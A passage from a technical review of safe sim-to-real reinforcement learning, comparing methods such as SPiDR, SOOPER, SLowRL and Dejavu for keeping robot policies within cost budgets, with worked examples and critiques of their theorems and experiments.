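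SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks on average over five training runs. Domain randomisation and training in a single simulator failed in all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the cart and pole and the three legged robots, but SPiDR was the only method to meet the limit on the race car.

SPiDR needs enough predictions per step (n) to estimate the variance. With n = 1 there is no variance, so the method reduces to ordinary domain randomisation. In tests with n from 1 to 128 on the three legged robots, the cost stayed within the budget in every task from n = 8 onwards. The reward hardly changed with larger n, and training took only slightly longer up to n = 32.

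The method also worked when the policy received only camera images of the cart and pole. During training, the penalty calculation still used the true positions and speeds from the simulator. This training took 33 minutes instead of 30.

As and colleagues report that SPiDR's reward was competitive with the best achievable in the test environment for four of the tasks, including the race car. But their theorem does not limit the loss of reward. The penalty can keep the agent away from situations that are safe in reality but hard to simulate, and the loss depends on how much reward those situations offer.

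### Inferring the target's dynamics

A single policy for all simulators has to use the same action in a given state whether the robot is light or heavy. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) lets the agent infer which dynamics it faces. An encoder network summarises recent steps in the target environment as a few numbers, called a latent variable, which the policy and both critics receive as an additional input. The networks' weights stay fixed after training, unlike in methods that continue learning on the robot.

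The summary is unreliable at first, so the agent starts cautiously. Its cost critic predicts the distribution of future cost, and early on the agent averages only the upper part of it. If that average exceeds the budget, the agent adjusts its action to lower the predicted cost. As it collects more steps, it includes more of the distribution in the average and becomes less cautious.

Without this caution, the expected cost is at most

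d + L ε(N)

where ε(N) is the expected error in the latent variable after N steps in the target, and L limits how fast the expected cost changes with that variable. The bound assumes that the policy meets the budget when the latent variable is correct and that the target's dynamics lie within the range of the training simulators. Han and Feng prove that a sufficient level of caution exists once N is large enough, which leaves the first steps without a guarantee. They choose the level from simulated data, and in practice use the median over the simulated environments, so the margin may be too small for many of them.

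They compared their method with SPiDR on PointGoal2 and on a driving task in which a car has to smooth out stop-and-go traffic without getting too close to other vehicles. All the tests were in simulation, and some used settings outside the training range, which the method's assumptions don't cover.

| Method | PointGoal2: reward | PointGoal2: cost (limit 10) | Driving: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) |
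|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variable with adjustable caution | 49.6 | 8.9 | 364.9 | 16.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 279.9 | 18.5 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405.3 | 21.6 |
| Single simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284.4 | 31.0 |

SPiDR slightly exceeded the cost limit in PointGoal2, by less than the reported variation, and met it in the driving task. In PointGoal2, it had a much lower cost than domain randomisation but only about half the reward. Some of domain randomisation's extra reward came from ignoring the limit, so the gap overstates how much reward was lost to safety. However, Han and Feng observed that SPiDR's agent sometimes stopped completely to avoid costs, which suggests that safety did reduce its reward.

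Their tests were not ideal for SPiDR. They trained with much wider ranges than As and colleagues had used, for example masses between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal value instead of a fixed mass. Wider ranges make the predictions differ more, which raises the penalty, but they help an encoder learn to tell different dynamics apart.

The encoder accounted for most of the improvement in safety over a single simulator. With the encoder but without the adjustable caution, the cost on PointGoal2 was 10.1 and the reward was 54.2. Adding the caution lowered the cost by 1.3, enough to meet the limit, but also lowered the reward by 4.6. In the driving task, rewards varied so much between runs that the differences in the table are weak evidence of which method drives best.

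### Intermediate stages and known omissions

Testing or retraining the policy in a more accurate environment before using it on the robot can reveal errors that all the training simulators share. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) adds such an intermediate stage. According to As and colleagues, this stage consists of further training in a high-fidelity simulator, which requires a lot of computation. This training can correct only errors that the better simulator doesn't share.

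A designer who knows what a simulator leaves out may be able to limit the resulting error directly. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies systems in which one part drives another without being affected by it. In a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), for example, tilt determines sideways acceleration, but position has no effect on tilt.

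The policy learns in a simplified simulator where the drone takes on any requested tilt at once. On the full system, a conventional controller turns the rotors to follow the requested tilt, with some delay and error. If the policy fails with a probability of at most δ in the simplified simulator, the probability that the drone stays safe for the whole flight is at least

1 − δ − L (e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

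Here e₀ is the initial tracking error, and D is an upper bound on the total change in requested tilt over the flight. The controller leaves at most a fraction α of the tracking error after each step, and each unit of change in the requested tilt adds β to the error. L measures how much a tilt error changes the probabilities of the next position and speed.

Suppose δ = 0.025, L = 0.05, β = 0.5, D = 1 and the initial error is zero. A controller that removes half of the error at each step (α = 0.5) guarantees safety with a probability of at least 92.5%, but one that removes only a tenth (α = 0.9) lowers the guarantee to 72.5%. An engineer can measure the tracking error on the drone and reduce it with a better controller, unlike the gap between a simulator and an unknown reality. The guarantee also covers the chance of ever leaving the safe region, while SPiDR's covers only the expected cost.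 It still assumes that the simplified simulator is exactly right about everything except the tilt.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly to a point on the edge of its permitted area. They varied how quickly the controller reacted and how strongly it damped oscillations, and tested each combination from 100 starting conditions. The drone left the permitted area only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors.

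The results agree with the direction of the theorem but don't test the bound. The published equations for the quadrotor contain no random disturbances, so even a tiny tilt error leads to a different next state. The two next-state distributions therefore don't overlap, however close the states are, and no finite L exists. The theorem applies to a drone in gusty air, where nearby tilts lead to overlapping ranges of outcomes, but not strictly to the simulated drone.

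## Falling back on a simulator-trained policy while learning on the real robot

A policy trained with SPiDR's penalty may be safe on the real robot but slower than necessary, because it avoids whatever the simulators disagree about. Data from the robot would show how much of this caution is needed, but a policy that keeps learning there can become unsafe. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026), therefore keeps the cautious policy unchanged and trains a second one alongside it. The second policy acts only while switching to the cautious one would still be expected to keep the episode within its cost budget.

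### Forecasting the cost of a handover

The cautious policy, called the prior, can come from randomised simulators or recorded data. The second policy, the learner, starts as a copy of the prior in most of the experiments and then changes with experience.

The agent also learns a dynamics model from the robot's data. The model is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state. The average of their predictions serves as the forecast, and their standard deviation u(s, a) measures its uncertainty. With this model, the agent estimates the cost of taking action a in state s and following the prior from then on:

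Q_pess(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ_p u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

As in SPiDR, the weight λ_p determines how much uncertainty adds to the cost. Searching all plausible models for the one with the highest cost would take too much computation, but Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough λ_p, the penalised cost is at least as high as the cost under that model. An ordinary cost critic can learn Q_pess if it receives c + λ_p u instead of c.

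At each step t, the learner proposes an action, and the robot executes it if

discounted cost so far + γᵗ Q_pess(sₜ, aₜ) < d

Otherwise the prior takes over. The published rule repeats this test at every step, but the safety proof requires the prior to keep control until the end of the episode.

Suppose a small car with a budget of 5 has to reach a goal behind some tyres. The table shows three tests from one episode, without discounting. The last two are from consecutive steps.

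| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted cost, with the prior driving afterwards | Margin for uncertainty | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross open floor | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Learner |
| Pass close to a tyre | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Learner |
| Speed through a narrow gap | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 5.5 | Prior |

The handover keeps the expected cost within the budget because the test one step earlier already included the cost of letting the prior drive from the next state onwards. That total was 4.5, so if the forecast is a true upper bound, the expected cost of the episode is at most 4.5. The car's data from this episode also improve the model. If the margin for the gap later falls from 2 to 0.5, the total for the rejected action will be 4 and the learner may try it.

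The safe guide of Yang and colleagues takes over only after a cost has occurred, possibly in a state it rarely encountered in training. SOOPER's forecast starts from the state in which the prior would have to take over. If the prior would perform badly there and the model predicts this correctly, the forecast is high and the prior takes over earlier.

### Ending imagined episodes at the handover

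Steps on a real robot are scarce, so the learner trains mainly on imagined episodes, which the agent simulates with its learned model. SOOPER ends an imagined episode as soon as the prior would take over, and gives the learner a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the prior's return from that state. If imagined episodes ignored the switching rule, the learner would plan routes that the prior interrupts on the robot.

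Suppose a learner that completes the route through the gap earns 10. The rule interrupts the learner after it has earned 3, and the prior earns another 4 on the way to the goal, so the route is worth only 7. A detour that never triggers the rule earns 8, so the learner chooses the detour. Without the early ending, the learner would value the gap at 10, keep proposing it and receive 7 each time.

Some earlier methods also ended episodes when the fallback policy took over, but they required the designer to choose the final reward. If the penalty is too small, the learner stays dependent on the fallback, and if it is too large, the learner avoids routes on which a late handover would be worthwhile. SOOPER avoids this choice by tying the final reward to the fallback policy's performance. This also turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so SOOPER needs no Lagrange multiplier.

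The learner also receives a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty u(s, a). Uncertainty makes an action more attractive but raises its cost forecast, so the learner seeks out unfamiliar situations as long as the switching rule allows them. The resulting data reduce the uncertainty, which lowers the forecasts and permits a wider range of behaviour. On the cart and pole, an intermediate bonus worked best, because a small one led to too little exploration and a large one sacrificed too much reward.

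Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in this task and in a simulated race car task. Costs then remained high, and the agent did not reach the best safe performance. With the early endings, the agent used the prior less often as training went on.

### What the theorems cover

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is within the budget in every training episode. Its proof repeats the argument from the car example for each step. The proof requires the prior to meet the budget from the usual starting states, but not from every state, because the forecast accounts for the prior's cost elsewhere. If the prior exceeds the budget from those starting states, SOOPER has no safe policy to fall back on.

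The regret theorem concerns reward. The regret of an episode is the difference between the expected reward of the best safe policy and that of the agent. Over N episodes, the total regret grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √N

up to a constant factor, where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the dynamics from its data. If Γ stayed constant, a hundred times as many episodes would increase the total regret tenfold, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. Γ also grows with N, however, and the average loss is sure to vanish only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). Several earlier methods guarantee only a good final policy and allow arbitrarily low reward before that.

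The theorem also assumes that, from every state, the prior incurs no more cost than the optimal policy. Suppose the optimal route goes through a gap between two tyres. A skilled learner can cross it without cost, but the prior would hit both tyres if it took over halfway. The forecast then rules out the gap even when the model is perfect. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases SOOPER converges only to the best policy that the prior can safely back up.

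Another limitation follows from testing each action against the whole budget. Suppose in the fast/slow problem, with a budget of 1, the prior always chooses "slow". The rule always rejects "fast" because its cost of 4 exceeds the budget, so the agent's reward stays at 4 per episode however good its model becomes. A policy that chooses "fast" just under a quarter of the time is also safe by the CMDP definition, and its average reward is almost 5.5. The regret proof appears to overlook this case, because it treats the optimal policy's average safety margin as if every action had at least that margin. The theorem is more convincing when the best policy stays within the budget in every run.

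The advantage of this strictness is that, if the agent knows the cost function, the cost incurred under the learner stays below the budget in every run. Bad luck or a wrong forecast, for example, can push a run over the budget only after the prior has taken over.

### Assumptions and neural networks

The proofs describe the dynamics with a kernel, a function that determines how similar the outcomes of two actions must be. The experiments use neural networks, for which most of the proofs' assumptions are less well supported.

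| Assumption | Support for it on a robot |
|---|---|
| The prior meets the budget under every plausible model | Pessimistic training aims for this, and trials can check the prior on the one real system |
| The true outcome always lies within the model's stated uncertainty | Recorded data can test this, but only for the situations they contain |
| Dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, at a known maximum rate | Plausible for free motion, doubtful for collisions |
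| The dynamics belong to a known class of functions with limited complexity | A hope, since a neural network learns its own features |
| Disturbances are Gaussian and of known size | Simulated tests with other disturbances give some support |

Safety depends most on how accurate the predicted uncertainty is. An engineer can compare it with the model's errors on held-out data and rescale it if the errors are larger than predicted. This doesn't help in states the robot has never visited, where all the networks may make the same wrong prediction. SPiDR has the same weakness when its simulators share an error. An ensemble that learns from the robot's data can correct such an error, but only after the robot has reached states where it occurs.

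The theory also gives a formula for the pessimism weight:

λ_p = C γ (1 + √n) β / ((1 − γ) σ)

Here n is the number of state variables, σ is the size of the random disturbances, β scales the model's uncertainty, and C is at least the highest cost per step. With γ = 0.99, C = 1, n = 4, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then add 297 to the forecast, so the learner would hardly ever act, even though the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 if no step costs more than 1.

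In practice, the weight therefore has to be smaller and tuned, so the formula no longer guarantees safety. When Wendl and colleagues varied the weight on the cart and pole, larger values met the constraint more consistently but earned less reward. On a robot, tuning would have to start from a large weight, as with SPiDR.

### Simulated tests

Wendl and colleagues trained priors with SPiDR, then let SOOPER learn in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the priors. Four of the tasks differed in settings such as pole length, friction or motor strength. For the race car task, they trained the prior on the simpler of the two car models used to test SPiDR, and SOOPER then learned on the more realistic one.

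The researchers compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same priors. SAILR also uses a backup policy and ends episodes when it intervenes. The other two, CRPO and a primal-dual method that adjusts a multiplier, are standard ways to solve constrained problems but don't guarantee safety during learning. Each experiment used five random seeds, and they estimated a policy's cost from 128 episodes.

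SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in all five tasks. In each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed safe. Neither the tests nor the theorem shows that every episode stays within the limit.

The prior can serve both as a fallback and as a starting point for the learner. To separate these roles, the researchers halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. Two agents that started learning from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even though one of them used SOOPER's prior as its fallback. An agent that started from the prior and fell back on a hand-written braking policy was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Starting from the prior was therefore essential in this task, and a fallback that continues towards the goal sped up learning.

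Other variations tested how much SOOPER depends on its setting:

- **Different priors.** In a harder navigation task, SOOPER reached about the same final performance from three priors with different degrees of caution, and it stayed within the limit with all of them.
- **Disturbed actions.** The researchers added uniform noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The priors had trained without this noise, but SOOPER still met the constraint without a loss of performance.
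- **Recorded data.** A prior trained on two million recorded steps, with penalties for uncertain predictions, replaced the simulator-trained one. SOOPER outperformed the other methods and stayed safe.
- **Camera images.** On the cart and pole, the policy received three successive images of 64 × 64 pixels. The dynamics model predicted changes in a compressed version of these images, and SOOPER reached almost optimal performance within the limit.

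The results with recorded data are useful where no simulator exists, but collecting two million steps also requires a policy that is safe enough. The camera test shows that the model doesn't need true positions and speeds as inputs, but the test covers only one task, and the image encoder had already been trained on similar scenes.

### Learning on a real race car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car, with much the same task and costs as the SPiDR tests. The car took 60 actions per second, and delays in its motors and position measurements made it harder to control.

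Wendl and colleagues trained the prior in a simulator and ran SOOPER on the car with five random seeds. By the end of training, the reward was about twice the prior's, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. They report averages and standard errors, which could obscure a few high-cost episodes. The result is still stronger evidence than a zero-shot test, because the policy changed repeatedly while the physical car was driving.

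In a second experiment, they trained the prior on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving. Over five seeds, SOOPER again improved on the prior while staying within the limit. The recordings came from the simulator-trained policy, so the experiment doesn't show how to obtain the first safe data without a simulator.

### An earlier method without a fallback

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, had already transferred an ensemble's uncertainty estimates from simulators to a new environment. Their agent, CARL, first trains an ensemble of dynamics models in many source environments with different, hidden settings. The target environment's settings are also hidden, so the ensemble predicts a range of outcomes for each plan.

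CARL chooses actions by planning with the ensemble, without a separate policy network. At each step, it samples many action sequences, simulates them with the ensemble, executes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. It ranks sequences by their average predicted reward while training in the source environments, but by the average reward over the worse half of predicted outcomes in the target.

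Suppose the predicted rewards are 12, 11, 2 and 1 for a fast turn, and 6, 6, 5 and 5 for a slow one. The fast turn has the higher average (6.5 against 5.5), but its worse half averages 1.5, compared with 5 for the slow turn, so CARL chooses the slow turn. If data from the target then show that the fast turn works, its predictions move closer together and CARL chooses the fast turn.

This version can miss dangers that don't reduce the reward, such as cutting a corner over the kerb. A second version also trains the ensemble to predict catastrophic states and subtracts a penalty proportional to their predicted probability. The designer has to choose the size of this penalty, as with any fixed penalty.

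Zhang and colleagues tested CARL in four simulated settings. After training on poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long, it balanced poles up to 2.5 units long. It also controlled a running robot with a different joint disabled, a wider car and a robot hand with larger balls. CARL earned more reward with fewer catastrophic failures than the methods they compared it with.

CARL and SOOPER both become less cautious as the target data reduce their uncertainty. But CARL has no cost budget and no policy to fall back on. If all its sampled plans look dangerous, it has to execute the best of them. SOOPER can switch to its prior policy before the robot reaches such a state, but that policy must already work in the target.

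### How fine-tuning erases a simulator-trained policy

SOOPER's prior can't deteriorate because training never changes it. A more common approach is to fine-tune the simulator policy itself on the robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) found, in more than 100 training runs on physical robots, that fine-tuning can quickly erase what the policy has learned.

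The researchers used SAC on a race car, a Unitree Go1 and a Franka arm that lifts a cube. In the usual form of SAC, the policy and its critic learn at the same rate. This form failed to improve the simulator-trained policy on any of the three robots, even when the researchers first filled the replay buffer with data from the unchanged policy.

The cause is a feedback loop between the critic and the policy. The critic learned action values in the simulator, so its predictions may be wrong on the robot. The policy shifts towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. These actions take the robot to states with less data, where the critic is even less reliable, and the next update can make the policy worse. In a simulated race car with a mild mismatch, the critic's overestimates spread as performance fell.

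As and colleagues analyse this loop by asking how much of the critic's error remains when the policy changes. If each critic update leaves a fraction q of the error and the policy changes only after M such updates, the resulting error in the policy update is at most proportional to

policy learning rate × q^M

With q = 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error, and 20 updates leave 12%. The researchers also reduced the policy's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001. Together, these changes would make the bound about 220 times smaller. The analysis assumes the critic is already close to the right values for the current data, so it is more useful for explaining why the changes help than for predicting how much.

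They found three measures that made fine-tuning more stable:

1. Update the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and with a low learning rate. This was crucial on all three robots.
2. Run the unchanged policy for a few episodes before updating anything, so that the critic first learns from real data. Without this step, performance dropped noticeably on the Go1 and the race car, while the arm learned well anyway.
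3. Keep old data in the replay buffer. Half of each batch can come from the simulator or from earlier runs at first, and this share then falls to zero. Simulator data made learning faster and more stable, and data from earlier real runs also improved later ones.

With these measures, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including resets. The race car parked faster and more precisely after 20 episodes. The Go1 also became more stable, but the researchers had trained its initial policy on a narrow range of speeds to leave room for improvement. A policy trained on the full range in 8,192 parallel simulators transferred well without further learning.

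Each experiment used three random seeds and set no cost limit. People reset the robots and were responsible for safety, so the study doesn't show that stable fine-tuning is safe. It does suggest why copied safe policies often become unsafe, since the same loop can erase safe behaviour when a reward critic overestimates the value of a dangerous action.

Retaining simulator data could also make a cost critic inaccurate. Suppose "fast" has a cost of 2 in the simulator and 4 in reality. A critic that learns equally from both predicts about 3, and in the fast/slow problem this error put the agent a third over its budget. Running the unchanged policy first avoids this error because all its data come from the robot, and it adds no risk beyond that of the initial policy.

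### Changing only a small part of the network

Another way to preserve the simulator policy is to freeze its weights and learn a small correction. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from the fine-tuning of large language models. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA changes the result to

W x + B A x

Training changes only A and B. At rank 1, the lowest possible, A is a single row and B is a single column. The correction is then always a multiple of B, and the input determines only which multiple. For a layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs, this means training 768 numbers instead of 131,072. B starts at zero, so the robot initially follows exactly the policy it learned in simulation.

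SLowRL adds a filter that hands control to a recovery policy when the robot is about to tilt too far. The recovery policy is trained in randomised simulators to return the robot to a stable standing position, and SLowRL uses the same one for different tasks. Unlike SOOPER, SLowRL has no cost budget and doesn't add up the expected cost of a handover.

Daneshmand and colleagues fine-tuned policies for a four-legged Unitree Go2 with PPO. They compared SLowRL with training all the weights, both with and without the filter and recovery policy. The table shows the average number of failures, such as falls and collisions, over four random seeds.

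| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no filter | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights, with filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The filter and the low-rank updates each reduced failures. According to the accompanying text, SLowRL had no failures in any run, but the value for jumping contradicts this. The text is also unclear about whether the robots in this comparison were simulated or real.

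SLowRL reduced fine-tuning time by 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping, an average of 46.5%. These times are for moving the policy from one simulator to another that ran in real time, not to the physical robot. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the saving to fewer falls and restarts. However, training all the weights took about as long with the filter as without it, which suggests that the low-rank updates saved most of the time. Daneshmand and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each method and used a rate ten times higher for SLowRL.

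The SLowRL experiments on the physical Go2 covered only jumping. SLowRL raised the average reward from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes, while the reward levelled off near −15 when all the weights were trained with the filter. These results support the claim that low-rank updates learn faster, but not the 46.5% figure.

Rank 1 also learned faster than ranks 2, 4 and 8 in a 75-minute test, and the higher ranks had not overtaken it after 230 minutes. This suggests that a small correction was enough for the mismatch in these tasks. All the tests were on flat ground, and Daneshmand and colleagues expect that stairs or debris may require a higher rank.

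The critic needed a correction too. When they froze the critic and adapted only the policy, training failed to produce a good gait, and the critic's final error was almost 30 times as large. This agrees with evidence from As and colleagues that a critic trained in a simulator can mislead a policy on new dynamics.

The same problem affects the filter. Daneshmand and colleagues report, without giving measurements, that safe regions learned only in simulation often didn't match the real robot, so a person has to specify which tilts count as safe. A hand-set limit on tilt is easy to check, but it covers only the dangers the designer thought of.

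## Testing a simulator-trained policy before it acts

The direct way to find out whether a simulator-trained policy meets its cost budget on the real system is to run it there, which is how As and colleagues choose SPiDR's pessimism weight. But an unsafe policy does harm during the trial. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose a test that a policy must pass before it takes its first action in the target environment.

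Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, requires a safe policy already in use, such as an older controller. This incumbent keeps running and records its states, actions and costs, while engineers train a candidate in a simulator to replace it. From the incumbent's records, Dejavu calculates an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost in the target environment. The candidate takes over only if the bound is within the budget, and then becomes the incumbent for the next test. Tangri and Calliess ask whether such updates can go on forever with a high probability that every deployed policy is safe, however inaccurate the simulator is. SOOPER's learner, by comparison, acts on the robot from the start, with a fallback policy ready to take over.

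### Estimating one policy's cost from another's runs

Importance sampling estimates the candidate's average cost from the incumbent's records by weighting each recorded action by the candidate's probability of taking it divided by the incumbent's. If the incumbent in the fast/slow problem picks "fast" with probability 0.1 and the candidate would pick it with probability 0.2, "fast" appears in the records half as often as it would under the candidate, so each recorded "fast" counts twice. The weighted average cost is then 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8, which equals the candidate's true cost of 0.2 × 4.

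The probability of a longer run is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. Both policies face the same environment, so dividing the candidate's product by the incumbent's cancels everything except the action probabilities. The weight after step t is therefore

ρₜ = product over all steps i ≤ t of π_candidate(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π_incumbent(aᵢ|sᵢ)

The cost at step t can't depend on later actions, so it needs only the ratios up to that step. This gives the formula for per-decision importance sampling, where the expectation is over the incumbent's runs:

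C(π_candidate) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ρₜ cₜ ]

The formula doesn't use a simulator or a model of the dynamics, so errors in either can't bias the estimate. But the incumbent must have some probability of taking every action the candidate might take. A deterministic incumbent always takes the same action in a given state, so its records contain no data on the other actions available there.

### How small differences multiply

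If the incumbent takes an action with probability 0.5 and the candidate would take it with probability 0.55, the ratio is 1.1. A run with that ratio at each of 50 steps has a weight of 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117, so it counts as much as 117 runs with a weight of 1. A run with a ratio of 0.9 at every step has a weight of only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. The average weight is still 1, but a few runs with large weights dominate the estimate, so a reliable result requires a lot of data.

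The candidate therefore has to stay close to the incumbent. Dejavu encourages this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies during simulator training. For small differences, the logarithm of each step's ratio has a variance of about twice the divergence. With a divergence of 0.001 at every step, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 0.3 after 50 steps and 1.4 after 1,000, at which point one standard deviation changes the weight by a factor of about four. A large change in behaviour requires a series of small updates, each with new data from the latest incumbent.

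### An earlier test with a fixed amount of data

A decision to deploy a policy also has to allow for chance in the data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) does this for rewards. The user chooses a minimum expected reward and an error probability δ, and the paper's method, HCPI, returns a policy below that minimum with a probability of at most δ. HCPI uses one fifth of the recorded runs to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. The split matters because a search that tested two candidates on the same data could wrongly accept either one, which could raise the error probability to as much as 2δ.

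HCPI can use an exact bound from the same researchers' *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), or one of two approximate bounds that need less data. The researchers tested all three on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. The exact bound found a safe improvement with 900 runs, or with 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. The best approximate bound needed as few as 50. HCPI wrongly accepted fewer than 0.6% of policies, and the allowed rate was 5%.

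HCPI is awkward for a system that keeps changing. It fixes the amount of data in advance, so an engineer whose candidate narrowly fails can't simply collect more runs and repeat the test, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The risk of error also grows with repeated updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's upper bound on the probability of at least one error in k updates from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates.

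### A bound that stays valid after every run

Confidence sequences remain valid when results are checked repeatedly. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, used this for what they call gated deployment. The incumbent policy collects data while the candidate is held back, and the candidate replaces the incumbent as soon as the data show that it is better. Their method covers problems with a single decision, such as which treatment to give a patient, and Dejavu extends the idea to problems with many steps.

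They explain the bound as a series of bets. Let Y be the weighted cost of a run, divided by its highest possible value w so that it lies between 0 and 1. A sceptic doubts that the mean of Y is as high as some value m. She starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake b before each run, based only on earlier runs. After run n, her wealth K becomes

Kₙ(m) = Kₙ₋₁(m) × (1 + bₙ(m − Yₙ))

The bettor gains when the cost is below m and loses when it is above. If the true mean is m or higher, no betting strategy can make her wealth grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Wealth of 1/α is therefore strong evidence that the mean is below m. The upper bound uₙ separates the values of m that she has refuted this way from those she has not.

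Dejavu promotes the candidate as soon as

w uₙ + γᴴ c_max / (1 − γ) ≤ d

where d is the cost budget and c_max the highest cost of a step. The second term allows for costs after step H, where the recording ends. In terms of the bets, the candidate passes when the sceptic has won enough against the claim that its cost is at the limit. At α = 0.0125 she needs to multiply her wealth by 80, which takes about 440 runs if it grows by 1% per run.

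### Dividing the error allowance among endless updates

Dejavu sets a total error probability for the whole life of the system, because a fixed error probability for each test would eventually add up to more than 1. It releases this total in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. For a total of 0.05, the first three shares are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042.

Each release covers all the tests against one incumbent. The first candidate gets 0.0125, half of the first release. The other half is reserved in case that candidate fails, and is split among the later candidates as 0.00625, 0.0021, 0.0010 and so on. These levels must be fixed before the incumbent's data come in.

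When a candidate passes, its allowance carries over to the first test against the next incumbent. If the first candidate passes, the level for the next test is its 0.0125 plus two thirds of the second release, or 0.0181. After another success the level is 0.0212, and it approaches 0.032 if every candidate passes. If the first candidate fails and the second passes, only 0.00625 carries over, and the next level is 0.0104. Without this rule, the levels would shrink towards zero and each test would need more data than the last.

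The allowance used to test a promoted policy can be reused because it covers only the risk of promoting an unsafe policy. If the promoted policy is safe, its test caused no such error. If it is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and further errors don't make that failure more likely. The allowance for a refused candidate can't be reused, because the candidate may have been unsafe and could have passed by luck.

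Dejavu also reuses data. After rejecting a candidate, it tests the next one on the same recorded runs and collects more only if necessary. After promoting a candidate, it starts again with the new incumbent's runs. Thomas and colleagues tried a version of HCPI that keeps its old test data after a promotion, but those data have influenced which policies ran later, so the exact guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

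### What the guarantee assumes

Given these conditions, Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most the total allowance plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe. An engineer can check the initial policy with the same kind of bound, using runs of that policy. Here too, a policy is "safe" if its expected cost is within the limit, even if some runs exceed it.

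The candidate must be independent of the data used to test it. Engineers can't use the incumbent's runs to correct the simulator and then test the resulting candidate on those runs. If a candidate fails, they also can't train a more cautious one in response and test it on the same data, because the test result carries information about that data. This condition is demanding because engineers would want to learn from recent real data and failed tests.

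The runs must also be independent, and the target must not change. A worn joint or a new floor can raise the candidate's cost after the test or make old recordings misleading. Tangri and Calliess leave environments that change, and systems that run without resets, to future work.

### Why clipping errs on the unsafe side

The bets require an upper bound on the weighted cost, so Dejavu caps each cumulative weight, at about 2.72 in the experiments. The proof assumes that the true weights never exceed this cap, but if the ratio is 1.1 at every step, the cumulative weight exceeds it after 11 steps.

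When a weight exceeds the cap, the estimate leaves out part of the candidate's cost, so an unsafe candidate can pass. For example, a run with a weight of 10 and a cost of 4 should contribute 40, but contributes only 10.9. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the estimate converges to a value that is too low.

The average weight after capping shows how often the cap applies, because it would be 1 if the cap never applied. It was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the three benchmarks, so the assumption failed in all of them. If the missing weight is spread evenly over the steps, the test could underestimate the cost by up to about 20, 8 and 1.3 under the theorem, against cost limits of 5, 8 and 1.4. The real error is probably much smaller, because these figures assume the maximum cost wherever weight is missing. But if the missing weight falls equally on costly and harmless steps, a true cost of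 6 in the first benchmark would be estimated as 4.8, which meets the limit of 5.

Capping the ratio at each step would be worse than capping the product of the ratios. Ratios above and below 1 partly cancel in the product, but a cap at each step lowers the high ratios before they can offset the low ones. If every ratio were capped at 1, the test would miss all of the candidate's cost above the incumbent's.

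Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, avoid the cap for single decisions. To find an upper bound on a quantity R between 0 and 1, they weight 1 − R and calculate a lower bound on it. With costs, missing weight would then lead the test to overestimate the candidate's cost, which is the safer error. Over 1,000 steps, however, this could make the test useless. In the first benchmark, the same cap would raise the estimated cost to at least 20, so no candidate could meet the limit of 5.

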